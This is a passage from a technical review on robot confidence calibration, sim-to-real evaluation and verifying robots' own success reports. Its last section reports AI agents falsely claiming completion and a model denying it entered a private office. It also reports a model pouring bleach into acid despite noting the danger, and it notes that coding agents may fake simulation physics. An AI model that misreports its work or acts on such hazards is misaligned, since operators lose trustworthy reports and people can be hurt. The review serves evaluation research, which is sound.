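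Yuan and colleagues calibrated with 80 scenarios and a target of 85%. They then tested two tasks on a physical arm, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions each:

| Success rate | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Model picks a movement, no calibration | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
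| Calibrated, after retraining | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a 15-point gain is three attempts. Even so, calibration and questions helped more when the instruction was ambiguous, as expected. For the cup, people steered the arm for about 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several controllers triggered the request.

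The block task reached about 73% overall after retraining, short of the 85% target. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting precise contact. Their guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are correct, which is hard to ensure in an unfamiliar place. When a simulated car in Seo and colleagues' work drove into a region missing from the training data, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe position. A world model trained on dry floors could similarly predict a successful delivery across a wet one, so the robot wouldn't choose "none of the above".

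The test scenarios also resembled the calibration scenarios. The researchers recalibrate after each round of retraining because retraining changes the controller's movements. Moving the robot to a different building also calls for recalibration.

### When the building changes

In a new building, a new score is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. If dim light raises the scores of successful attempts, most of those attempts could trigger false alarms. If a wet floor causes more failures but leaves the scores of successful attempts unchanged, the false-alarm rate stays at 10% while the robot succeeds less often.

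Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. The method gives a range for each measurement that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the ranges contained it 90.2% of the time when the test cases resembled the calibration cases. When the researchers picked test cases with a different mix of conditions, the figure fell to 82.2%.

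Their repair is to give past cases different weights. If *x* is what the robot observes, a past case gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*new(*x*) / *p*old(*x*),

so conditions that are more common in the new place count for more. The threshold is then the score at which the running total of weights reaches 90% of the whole, where the whole includes the new case's own weight. In the wing experiment, this restored the figure to 90.8% with the true weights. It reached 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier that had learned to tell old cases from new ones. The classifier needs observations from the new place but no outcomes, so a robot could collect them by looking around.

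Suppose dim hallways make up 20% of the old building and 60% of the new one. A past attempt in a dim hallway gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and one in a bright hallway gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Uneven weights make the data less informative. A common formula for the effective number of cases is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If 40 of the 200 past successes were in dim hallways, the formula gives 200²/400 = 100, so the 200 successes are about as informative as 100 equally weighted cases.

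Weighting requires that the same observation lead to the same outcomes in both places. If wet floors in one building look like dry floors in the other, the observations are the same, every weight is 1, and the stopping point doesn't change. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the old data must also cover every condition in the new place. Weighting can't make up for a kind of hallway that the robot has never tried.

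Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't assume that the kind of shift is known. The developer fixes the weights in advance, for example giving recent attempts more weight, and a formula limits how much of the guarantee can be lost. For independent attempts, the loss is at most

2 Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the conditions of past attempt *i* and those of the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With 200 equally weighted attempts and a distance of 0.05, the loss is at most about 10 points, so a 10% false-alarm rate could become 20%. With a distance of 0.5 or more, the formula allows a loss of nearly everything and is no help.

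This approach suits gradual changes such as wheel wear, where last week's attempts are a better guide than last year's. A move to a new building is abrupt, and all the past attempts were made somewhere else. Giving them all a weight of zero makes the bound on the loss zero, but it leaves no data, so the threshold becomes infinite. The distance is also unknown until the robot has worked in the new building.

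The third repair is to recalibrate with local attempts, which restores exchangeability if later attempts resemble them. Sinha and colleagues mention a small budget for trials before a drone delivery service opens in a new country. With 50 local successes and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest score. The false-alarm rate averages just under 10% across calibration sets, but for any one set of 50 it could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%. To limit missed failures, Luo and colleagues used about 50 unsafe cases in most of their experiments, and they consider it practical to collect a new set after a shift. Unsafe cases are easier to collect from driving records than from a robot that must, for example, break a glass to produce each one.

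### Two places that look the same

Some errors remain however well the robot's developers use the old data. Suppose two places give the robot exactly the same information before it acts, including its camera images, its map and anything people have told it. Its success rate is *p*₁ in one and *p*₂ in the other. The robot has the same input in both, so it gives the same report *r*. Its errors in the two places are |*r* − *p*₁| and |*r* − *p*₂|, and by the triangle inequality

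|*r* − *p*₁| + |*r* − *p*₂| ≥ |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

The two errors add up to at least the whole difference, so at least one of them is half the difference or more.

If the success rates are 95% on a dry floor and 35% on a wet one, a robot that gives the same report on both is wrong by at least 30 points on one of them. A report of 65% is off by 30 points on both floors, while a report of 95% is right on the dry floor and 60 points too high on the wet one. Choosing the report at random doesn't help, because the average error is still at least 30 points on one of the floors.

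The argument applies to any method because it depends only on the inputs being the same. A robot with a larger model, more training in the old building, recalibration or conformal prediction still gives the same output for the same input.

Real places rarely look exactly alike, but a partial difference only weakens the bound. If the total variation distance between what the robot observes in the two places is *d*, its average errors in those places add up to at least (1 − *d*)|*p*₁ − *p*₂|. If the wet floor is a little glossier and *d* is 0.2, the errors add up to at least 48 points, so at least one of them is 24 points or more.

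Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new place without assuming something about how that place differs from the old one. This holds even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, because different assumptions can fit the same data and imply different accuracies. They also propose a method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence on new inputs, and in their image and text tests it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method can work well when the change in the data affects the model's confidence, but by their proof it must fail for some other changes.

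How much a robot loses by being unable to tell wet floors from dry ones depends on the stakes. Suppose the two floors are equally common and a spill does four times as much harm as a delivery does good. The robot should then attempt a delivery only if its chance of success is above 80%. If a successful delivery counts as 1, an attempt is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 on a dry floor and 0.35 − 0.65 × 4 = −2.25 on a wet one. Attempting every delivery loses 0.75 on average, so a robot that can't tell the floors apart should decline them all and gain nothing. A robot that could tell them apart would deliver only on dry floors and gain an average of 0.375 per request, which is the most it should give up per request to identify the floor.

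### Probing, sensors and local trials

The robot can get past this limit only by getting information that differs between the two places. For example, it can probe the floor by rolling a few metres before it picks up the glass. As in the earlier example, suppose it slips on 80% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones. If it doesn't slip, its estimate of success rises from 65% to 84%, above the 80% bar. If it slips, the estimate falls to 42%. The average error of its reports drops from 30 points to about 15 on both floors. If the robot delivers only after a probe without a slip, it gains about 0.11 per request, so the probe is worthwhile if the loss from probing is smaller than that. The gain is less than a third of the available 0.375 because the robot still goes ahead on one wet floor in five.

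Any action a robot takes to probe its own ability must be safe and reversible, and it must test the property that matters for the task. Rolling across the floor, for example, won't show the robot that a jar's lid is glued on.

An extra sensor can let the robot distinguish the two places before it moves. In this example, a moisture sensor that was always right would remove the 30-point error. But it would detect only water, so two dry floors with different polish could still look the same. The developers also need outcomes from both wet and dry floors, or the robot will have no basis for using the new reading to estimate its chance of success.

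Local trials measure success directly, so they work even if nobody has guessed the hidden cause. If the success rate can only be 95% or 35%, ten trial deliveries are nearly always enough to tell which it is. The robot would succeed at least eight times with a probability of 99% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. Usually the success rate could be anything, and showing that it exceeds a high threshold then takes many more trials. To show with 95% confidence that the rate in a new building is above 95%, the robot would have to complete 59 deliveries without a failure. Using water in a plastic cup makes failures less harmful while still testing the robot on the real floor, though a plastic cup may be easier to carry than a glass.

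## Using simulation to predict performance on the real robot

Physical trials are slow and sometimes break glass. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed one controller on 18 physical tasks in *RoboDojo*, a benchmark of simulated and physical tasks for robot arms. The 180 attempts took 202 minutes, including scene resets, which is slightly slower than the one attempt a minute assumed earlier for calibration tests.

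A simulator can run many attempts in parallel, reset each scene instantly and check success from the exact position of every object. An evaluator can also flood a simulated hallway or wear down a simulated tyre without damaging anything. The results are useful only if they predict how the physical robot will perform.

### What a simulator leaves out

A physics simulator advances a scene in small time steps, using equations and values that its developers chose. It can differ from the physical world in these ways, among others:

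| What differs | In a typical simulator | On a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Simplified shapes touch, and sometimes pass through each other | A millimetre can decide whether a grasp holds |
| Friction | One chosen value per surface | Varies across a floor and changes when it gets wet |
| Soft objects | Particles or small patches stand in for cloth and liquid | Cloth folds and liquid splashes in ways that are hard to model |
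| Sensor noise | Clean images, unless developers add noise | Glare, blur and drifting calibration |
| Delay | The scene may pause while the controller computes | A tipping glass keeps falling |
| Wear | The robot is new in every attempt | Joints loosen and tyres wear smooth |

Errors in a simulator can be hard to see. Aggarwal and Welleck, who had coding agents write their simulations, warn that such agents may replace missing physics with an animation or adjust values until the behaviour looks right. They therefore had four other agents audit each simulation. One of the four tried to break the simulation using only commands the robot was allowed to give.

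Small physical errors can make a robot fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot and added a random error, averaging 10 cm, to every movement. Astra had solved all eight layouts without the error, but solved only three with it. On physical arms, Leet and colleagues found that the stronger language models were better at recognising and compensating for effects such as arm sag. A simulator without those effects could make strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

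### Success rate, ranking and calibration

An evaluator might want a simulator to predict the physical robot's success rate accurately, rank several controllers correctly, or produce confidence estimates that stay calibrated on the physical robot. A simulator that does one of these well may not do the others well.

Suppose a simulator gives two controllers success rates of 80% and 76%, and they achieve 77% and 79% on the physical robot. Both simulated rates are within three points of the physical rates, but the simulated ranking is wrong. If the simulated rates are instead 90% and 70% and the physical rates are 50% and 30%, the ranking is right, but a robot that learned its confidence from the simulated results would be overconfident by 40 points.

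Calibration can fail on the real robot even when the success rate is the same as in simulation. Suppose Robot B's 100 home deliveries from the earlier example took place in simulation, where it completed 54 of the 60 that it rated at 90% and 16 of the 40 that it rated at 40%. The physical robot also completes 70 of 100, but these are 42 of the 60 rated at 90% and 28 of the 40 rated at 40%. Both groups now succeed 70% of the time, so the ratings no longer help predict which deliveries will succeed, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.24.

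### The simulated robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how well simulated navigation results matched physical ones. They placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5-by-10-metre room in three arrangements, scanned each one in 3D and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They then ran nine controllers for a small wheeled robot on the same routes in the room and in the simulator. The robot had to stop within 20 cm of a goal. The 405 physical attempts took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

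If controller *i* has a success rate of *s*ᵢ in simulation and *q*ᵢ on the robot, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*) / √[Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² Σ(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)²],

where *s̄* and *q̄* are the averages over all the controllers. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The line doesn't have to be the one where both rates are equal. If every physical rate is 30 points below the simulated one, *r* is still 1.

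With simulator settings close to those of a 2019 public competition held in Habitat, the correlation between simulated and physical performance was only 0.18. All but one of the controllers succeeded in nearly every simulated attempt, but their physical success rates varied widely. A robot that based its confidence on its simulated record would have reported near-certainty with almost any of them.

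The main cause was a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping, and during training the controllers learned to use this to take shortcuts. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line went through a wall, so it recorded some routes as shorter than the shortest possible route. The same behaviour failed on the physical robot because its bump sensors stopped it on contact.

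Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation between simulated and real performance. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning off both sliding and random error worked best, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the simulator ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order, down from 9. Physical robots do move with some error, so the fact that zero error worked best suggests that the simulator modeled that error incorrectly.

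The improved figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine controllers and room. With only nine points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. The match also depended on scan quality. Removing 5% of the small triangles making up the scanned surfaces lowered the correlation by 23%.

Later work also found that a simulator has to resemble the particular physical test to predict its results. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared results on physical robots with those on a general simulated benchmark and found a correlation of −0.475, so better simulated results tended to go with worse physical ones. In simulations built to match the physical set-ups, the correlation was 0.895.

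### Manipulation in 2025 and 2026

Some simulators now predict physical results well on simple manipulation tasks. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated success rates for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with those from 752 physical picking tasks. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but less certain because there were fewer physical attempts. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks, and the simulated and physical success rates were roughly equal. This correlation combines results from four controllers at several levels of difficulty. Part of it may therefore come from the simulator predicting lower success rates in harder conditions, which is easier than ranking the controllers within one condition.

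Learned video simulators replace the physics equations with a model that generates camera images. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) trained the video model Veo 2 further on recordings of robots. The model uses the current images from four cameras and the robot's planned poses to generate the next images. The robot's controller plans its next movement from the generated images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge from the video whether the attempt succeeded.

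The team compared this with physical tests of eight versions of one VLA, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but gave lower success rates than the physical tests. To test new conditions, the team edited the starting image to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object, then built the same scene physically. For the strongest version, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would reduce performance the most and soft toys the least. The correlation across the kinds of change was 0.86, and the predicted rates were again too low. A robot that calibrated its confidence on these videos would probably be underconfident.

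If a wet floor looks dry in the first image, the generated video also has no reason to show a slip.

The agreement is weaker on harder and more varied tasks. Chen and colleagues tested 30 controllers on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks and 10 of them on its 18 physical ones. The rank correlation between those 10 controllers' average scores in the two settings is about 0.58. The VLA π0.5 came first of the 10 in both, but InternVLA-A1 was eighth in simulation and second on physical robots. The simulated and physical tasks are different, so the correlation doesn't measure the simulator's error alone. People steering the robots by hand succeeded in 76% of simulated attempts and all of the physical ones, so the two sets also aren't equally hard.

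Rankings can change within simulation too. In RoboDojo's standard scenes, a controller called Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22.0 out of 100 and one called Spatial Forcing scored 21.3. With random backgrounds, lighting and clutter, they scored 1.6 and 7.0.

A success rate also leaves out the consequences of a failure. One RoboDojo controller, DM0, moved so erratically on physical arms that people had to watch it closely and sometimes step in. In simulation, movements like that only lower the score. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra ranked first on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, ahead of 40 specialised controllers, with an average success rate of 22.5%, but they stopped its physical trials because its movements were damaging the hardware. A supervisor could not judge that risk from a confidence estimate trained on simulated success.

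### Physical tests at many sites

Comparing simulated results with those from one laboratory shows only how well the simulator predicts results in that laboratory. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) therefore had evaluators at seven academic institutions run more than 600 physical comparisons of seven controllers. In each comparison, the evaluator chose a task and ran two controllers one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which was which. The resulting ranking was more accurate than one from a fixed set of tests at a single site. *MolmoSpaces* used results from this network for its picking comparison.

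Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, expanded the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs and three frontier language models on four types of robot. In a separate test, the VLAs learned each task from 100 demonstrations, and their rankings on different types of robot agreed only weakly (0.24, where 1 means identical rankings). Each type of robot had its own tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a simulator that ranks controllers correctly for one arm may not do so for another.

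Choosing carefully which controllers to compare can also reduce the number of physical tests. When Nguyen and colleagues chose the most informative pairs, they needed 400 to 500 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the final ranking, compared with about 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly. But a comparison only shows which controller did better, so an evaluator checking calibration also has to record whether each attempt succeeded and what confidence the robot reported beforehand.

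### Correcting many simulated attempts with a few physical ones

A simulator with a known error can still be useful. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to measure the error on a few attempts and remove it from the rest. The evaluator runs *n* attempts both physically and in a simulated copy of the same scene, then runs *N* more in simulation only. If *Y* is a physical outcome and *f* a simulated one, the estimate of the physical success rate is

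(average of *f* over the *N* simulated attempts) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* pairs).

Suppose the robot with the glass succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. In 50 paired deliveries, it succeeds in 84% in simulation and 62% on the physical robot. The simulator overestimates success on the pairs by 22 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 22 = 63%. Without the correction, the 1,000 simulated attempts would give a 95% interval of 83% to 87%, which is narrow but far above the physical robot's success rate.

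The interval around 63% depends on how often the simulated and physical outcomes match within each pair. To a good approximation, its half-width is

1.96 × √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*),

where *V*₁ is the variance of *Y* − *f* over the pairs and *V*₂ is the variance of the simulated outcomes. The 50 pairs contain 42 simulated successes and 31 physical ones, so at least 11 pairs must have different outcomes. If 13 deliveries succeed only in simulation and 2 succeed only on the physical robot, there are 15. If the outcomes in each pair were unrelated, there would be about 21.

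| Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs, 11 with different outcomes | 63% | 51% to 75% |
| 50 pairs, 15 with different outcomes | 63% | 49% to 77% |
| 50 pairs, 21 with different outcomes | 63% | 46% to 80% |
| The 50 physical attempts alone | 62% | 49% to 75% |

Adding the simulator improves on the physical attempts alone only for the closest match in the table. Without a simulator, an equally narrow interval would take about 66 physical attempts instead of 50, so pairing saves about a quarter of them. With 15 mismatches, the simulator makes the estimate slightly less certain. Running more simulations barely helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Even with unlimited simulated attempts, the half-width in the best case would fall only from 11.7 points to 11.5.

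### When pairing saves physical attempts

Pairing reduces the number of physical attempts needed when there are enough simulated attempts and the difference *Y* − *f* varies less than the physical outcome *Y*. The correction removes a constant error in the simulator, but not an unpredictable one.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a physical arm that picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1 and used 60 pairs at a time. They tested two controllers, one that had learned a single task and the VLA π0, from either four or three starting object positions.

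| | Single-task controller | π0, four positions | π0, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean physical score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Mean simulated score, same scenes | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Correlation within pairs | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of physical scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Physical attempts saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

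In the last column, the simulated average was only five points too low, but pairing saved nothing. The robot nearly always succeeded, so there was little variation to predict, and the simulator didn't predict it. The single-task controller's simulated average was off by about the same amount, yet pairing saved the most for that controller. An evaluator should therefore run a small set of pairs and compare the two variances before building a large set of simulations.

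These correlations are lower than those in the simulator studies because they compare individual scenes. A simulator can match a controller's average performance without correctly predicting which attempts fail. To make the simulated and real attempts match more closely, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for both. They also averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different starting points, because a tiny change can turn a narrow success into a failure.

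The guarantee on the interval holds only if the evaluator chooses the physically tested scenes at random from all the scenes the estimate should cover. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because their additional simulated objects came from a public collection that they filtered to resemble the physical ones. The condition fails if the robot moves to a different building, as does the exchangeability assumption behind conformal thresholds.

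### A simulated robot at a live desktop

In *ROSWORLD*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a different gap between knowing how to do a task and physically doing it. Five frontier models attempted the same 40 computer tasks, such as editing a document or changing a setting. With direct software control of the mouse and keyboard, each model completed between 31 and 39 tasks. The models then had to use a robot to operate a physical keyboard and mouse, seeing the screen only through cameras.

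The models completed between 0 and 23 tasks with a single arm holding a rigid probe, and between 0 and 28 with two arms and dexterous hands. GPT-6 Astra did best with both, and two other models completed no tasks with either. Astra improved from 23 tasks to 28 with the hands, but Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 11 to 3. Most physical failures were shallow key presses, presses on the wrong key, or contact by other parts of the robot.

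The robot, keyboard and mouse in *ROSWORLD* are all simulated, while the computer they control runs real software. The results therefore don't measure the sim-to-real gap, and a physical robot could do better or worse. The simulator also pauses while the model decides what to do, which a physical scene wouldn't do.

The experiment does show how misleading a record from software can be. Across all five models, 185 of 200 desktop attempts succeeded (92.5%), compared with 49 of 200 attempts using the probe (24.5%). Models that based their forecasts for the probe on their desktop records would be overconfident by 68 percentage points on average.

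Simulation saved little time here. An attempt that used all 100 steps took two to five hours, mostly because the models were slow to respond. A faster simulator doesn't remove that delay when a frontier language model controls the robot.

### One interface for both kinds of test

Paired attempts are easier to run if the same software handles both the simulator and the physical robot. For their navigation tests, Kadian and colleagues wrote a program that let them switch from one to the other by changing one line of code. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general version for testing language models and VLAs.

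In their framework, a task consists of a scene, an instruction, scoring rules, a time limit and a number of attempts, and the scene can be physical or simulated. A separate component describes the robot, including which observations it supplies and which commands it accepts. An evaluator can therefore replace a simulated arm with a physical one and keep the instruction, the scoring rules and the model. The software also checks each command before the robot carries it out, for example to limit how far an arm can move at once. An evaluator should use the same limits in both settings, or the results may differ for reasons unrelated to physics.

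For every attempt, the framework saves the observations, the commands and the reason the attempt ended, including whether the model declared the task done or gave up. It therefore records claims of completion in the same format for simulated and physical attempts. The paper reports results only from a physical two-armed robot, so it shows that the interface works on that robot but not that simulated results would match. Once the first model was running, testing each additional model took three to eight hours.

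### Whether confidence carries over

The correlations above compare success rates or scores, so they don't show whether confidence calibrated in simulation stays calibrated on a physical robot. There is very little evidence on that question. The earlier experiment by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested it directly, and their simulation-trained confidence network did worse on a physical arm than always reporting 50%. But the robot and tasks changed too, so the result doesn't show how much of the error came from the simulator. VLAConf's physical attempts don't isolate the simulator's effect either, because its physical tasks were different from its simulated ones.

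A clearer test would change only whether the scenes are simulated or physical. The evaluator would build simulated copies of physical scenes, use simulated outcomes to fit a correction to the robot's confidence, and then keep that correction fixed. The robot would report its confidence before each of 100 attempts in simulation and 100 in the matching physical scenes. Scoring each set separately would show how much calibration and discrimination dropped in the physical scenes.

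Badithela and colleagues didn't test their correction on confidence, but it should work there too, because it applies to any score between 0 and 1, including the squared error (*c* − *y*)² that the Brier score averages. Suppose the Brier score is 0.15 over 1,000 simulated attempts, and over 50 paired attempts it is 0.16 in simulation and 0.27 on the physical robot. The corrected Brier score is 0.15 + (0.27 − 0.16) = 0.26.

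An evaluator could scan the hallway of a new building, as Kadian and colleagues did in about ten minutes for each arrangement of their room. The scan would record the floor's shape and colour but not its friction, so the evaluator could simulate the delivery at several friction values. If success ranges from 95% at the highest value to 35% at the lowest, the robot's confidence depends mainly on the floor's friction, which the simulator can't supply and someone has to measure.

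## Checking what the robot says it has done

Every method of scoring or correcting a robot's confidence depends on knowing how past attempts ended. In the field, the robot often supplies that information itself. If it wrongly reports that it put a glass on the table, the report closes the task and nobody goes back for the glass. The report also enters the log that developers later use to estimate success rates and fit corrections. A remote operator with no camera in the building may have no other evidence of what happened.

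### How false claims distort the record

Suppose a robot attempts 100 deliveries and a person inspects the table after each one:

| | Robot claims success | Robot claims failure | Robot makes no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass delivered | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Glass not delivered | 28 | 8 | 4 |

The robot logged 85 successes, but it delivered only 60 glasses. If it had given every delivery an 85% chance of success, it would appear perfectly calibrated when checked against its own log, but overconfident by 25 percentage points when checked against the person's record.

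The log can also hide a change of conditions. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of successes that the robot claims, and *b* the share of failures that it claims as successes. The success rate in the log is then

*r* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*).

Here *a* is 57/60, or 95%, and *b* is 28/40, or 70%. If the true success rate falls from 60% to 40% in a new building while *a* and *b* stay the same, the logged success rate falls only from 85% to 80%.

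An evaluator who has measured *a* and *b* can reverse the formula:

*p* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With *r* at 80%, this gives the correct 40%. But if spills are harder to see in the new building, *b* might rise to 80%. The log would then show 86%, and the old values of *a* and *b* would give an estimate of 64%, even though the robot's true success rate was still 40%. Some of the checked attempts therefore have to come from the new building.

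### Comparing claims with the world

The check has to be independent of the robot's own judgement. A simulator can read the position of every object. In a real building, a camera above the table, a scale under the tray or a person can check the result against the success criterion written before the test.

*CodeActionBench* shows how to record whether an agent's claim matches the outcome. The agent is supposed to end each attempt with a report and an explicit claim of success or failure. A program checks the outcome, and the agent never sees the result of that check. The benchmark counts an overclaim when the agent claims success after a failure, an underclaim when it claims failure after a success, and a missing claim when it makes neither claim.

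Overclaims can be measured as a share of all claims of success or as a share of all failures. In the example, the 28 false claims are 33% of the robot's 85 claims of success and 70% of its 40 failures. An operator who receives a claim of success needs the first figure, but that figure depends on how often the robot succeeds. In the new building with a 40% success rate, 42 of 80 claims would be false, or 53%, even if the robot was no more likely to misreport a failure.

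Published tests use both totals. *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, counts how often an agent ended an attempt wrongly believing the task was done. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) classified all 63 failures in GPT-6 Astra's 800 attempts at RoboMME, a set of simulated tasks that require memory.

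| Test | Controller | False claims of success | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboARCade* | Sol | 63% | 24 claims |
| *RoboARCade* | Opus | 60% | 57 claims |
| *RoboARCade* | Fable, two interfaces | 45% and 41% | 53 and 64 claims |
| *RoboARCade* | Astra, two interfaces | 38% and 33% | 66 and 60 claims |
| *CodeActionBench* | Three configurations | 15%, 34% and 27% | Failed attempts |
| Jedlicki and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 63 failed attempts |

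Even in the best result in *RoboARCade*, one in three claims of completion was false. The agents seldom said they couldn't do the task, and only one to six attempts per configuration ended that way. They also misjudged their progress during the task. When they moved on from one named object to another part of the task, they had left the first part undone in 32% to 75% of cases.

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and finish a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the open-weight model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept navigating. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal without reporting it in only four attempts. A delivery robot with this fault could keep driving until its time ran out, and the log would not record a success.

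### Looking again before reporting

Many false claims come from agents that don't check. In *RUIBench*, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

The benchmark's developers tried giving the agent automatic checks on each action. Telling it which actions had failed lowered the share of failed attempts that it reported as successes from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered the share to 75.0%, but the agent didn't complete more tasks. Checks on individual actions can miss a failed task, because a robot can grasp, lift and release a glass correctly and still put it on the wrong table. The checks also agreed with human labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements. A check that is wrong about one placement in five can't be used to confirm that a robot succeeds 95% of the time.

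*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) uses a separate vision-language model to judge whether the robot has finished. A false "done" from this checker stops the arm too early, and the next steps start from the wrong state. The system therefore describes the goal as a state of the scene, such as "the cup is on the tray", instead of an action. It runs the checker only when the robot's own sensors suggest that something has happened, such as an object leaving the gripper, and only for the last state before the robot drives elsewhere.

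Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, test ten models in their Embodied Agent Arena, which scores the recorded state of the environment regardless of what the agent says. In one part, models attempt ten sequences of five goals each and get credit only for progress that the simulator has verified. Five models reached the first goal in seven or eight of the ten sequences, but the number of sequences in which they reached the third goal ranged from zero to seven.

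The arena's records show how an agent can mistake performing an action for achieving its result. DeepSeek's model moved a gripper to within 2.8 mm of its target above a sphere, but four later checks found that it wasn't holding the sphere. In another task, DeepSeek's model and Gemini 4 Argon each approached a couch, issued the command to sit, declared themselves seated and stopped, but both failed the check. However, no model passed any of the eight sitting tasks, and the check doesn't show which condition was unmet, so a fault in the check is hard to rule out.

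### Mistake or dishonesty

A false report is dishonest only if the system had information that contradicted it. Most of the false claims above don't meet that standard. The robot may have misjudged the scene or used a different definition of "done".

Jedlicki and colleagues found a clear case of the second kind. Of the 25 premature claims in their test, 23 came from one task, in which GPT-6 Astra had to move a cube to a target in the way a video demonstrated. When the video showed a push, the simulator counted the task as complete only if the gripper ended up open. Astra stopped with the gripper closed, in 11 cases while still holding the stick it had pushed with. In one recorded case it described the cube as centred on the target, which may have been true. Astra completed all 21 pick-and-place versions, in which it had to release the cube to put it down.

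Other evidence points more towards dishonesty. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios for *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the scenarios were hypothetical questions in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

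The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the figures don't reflect real-world rates. Poor perception could explain the knife, but the denials are harder to explain that way because they contradict what the model knew or suspected. The 62 runs also combine two faults. If the model knew it had entered the office, its report was false. If it only suspected that it had, it should have reported the doubt, and its denial was too certain.

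Evaluators can look for that kind of contradiction in a model's reasoning trace, the text that some models produce before they answer. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory task in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash poured bleach into hydrochloric acid. Before pouring, it wrote in its trace that the mixture releases chlorine gas and that it would mention this afterwards. After pouring, it told the operator that it had done so because the step was on the run sheet. Pouring the bleach was dangerous, but the model didn't hide what it had done.

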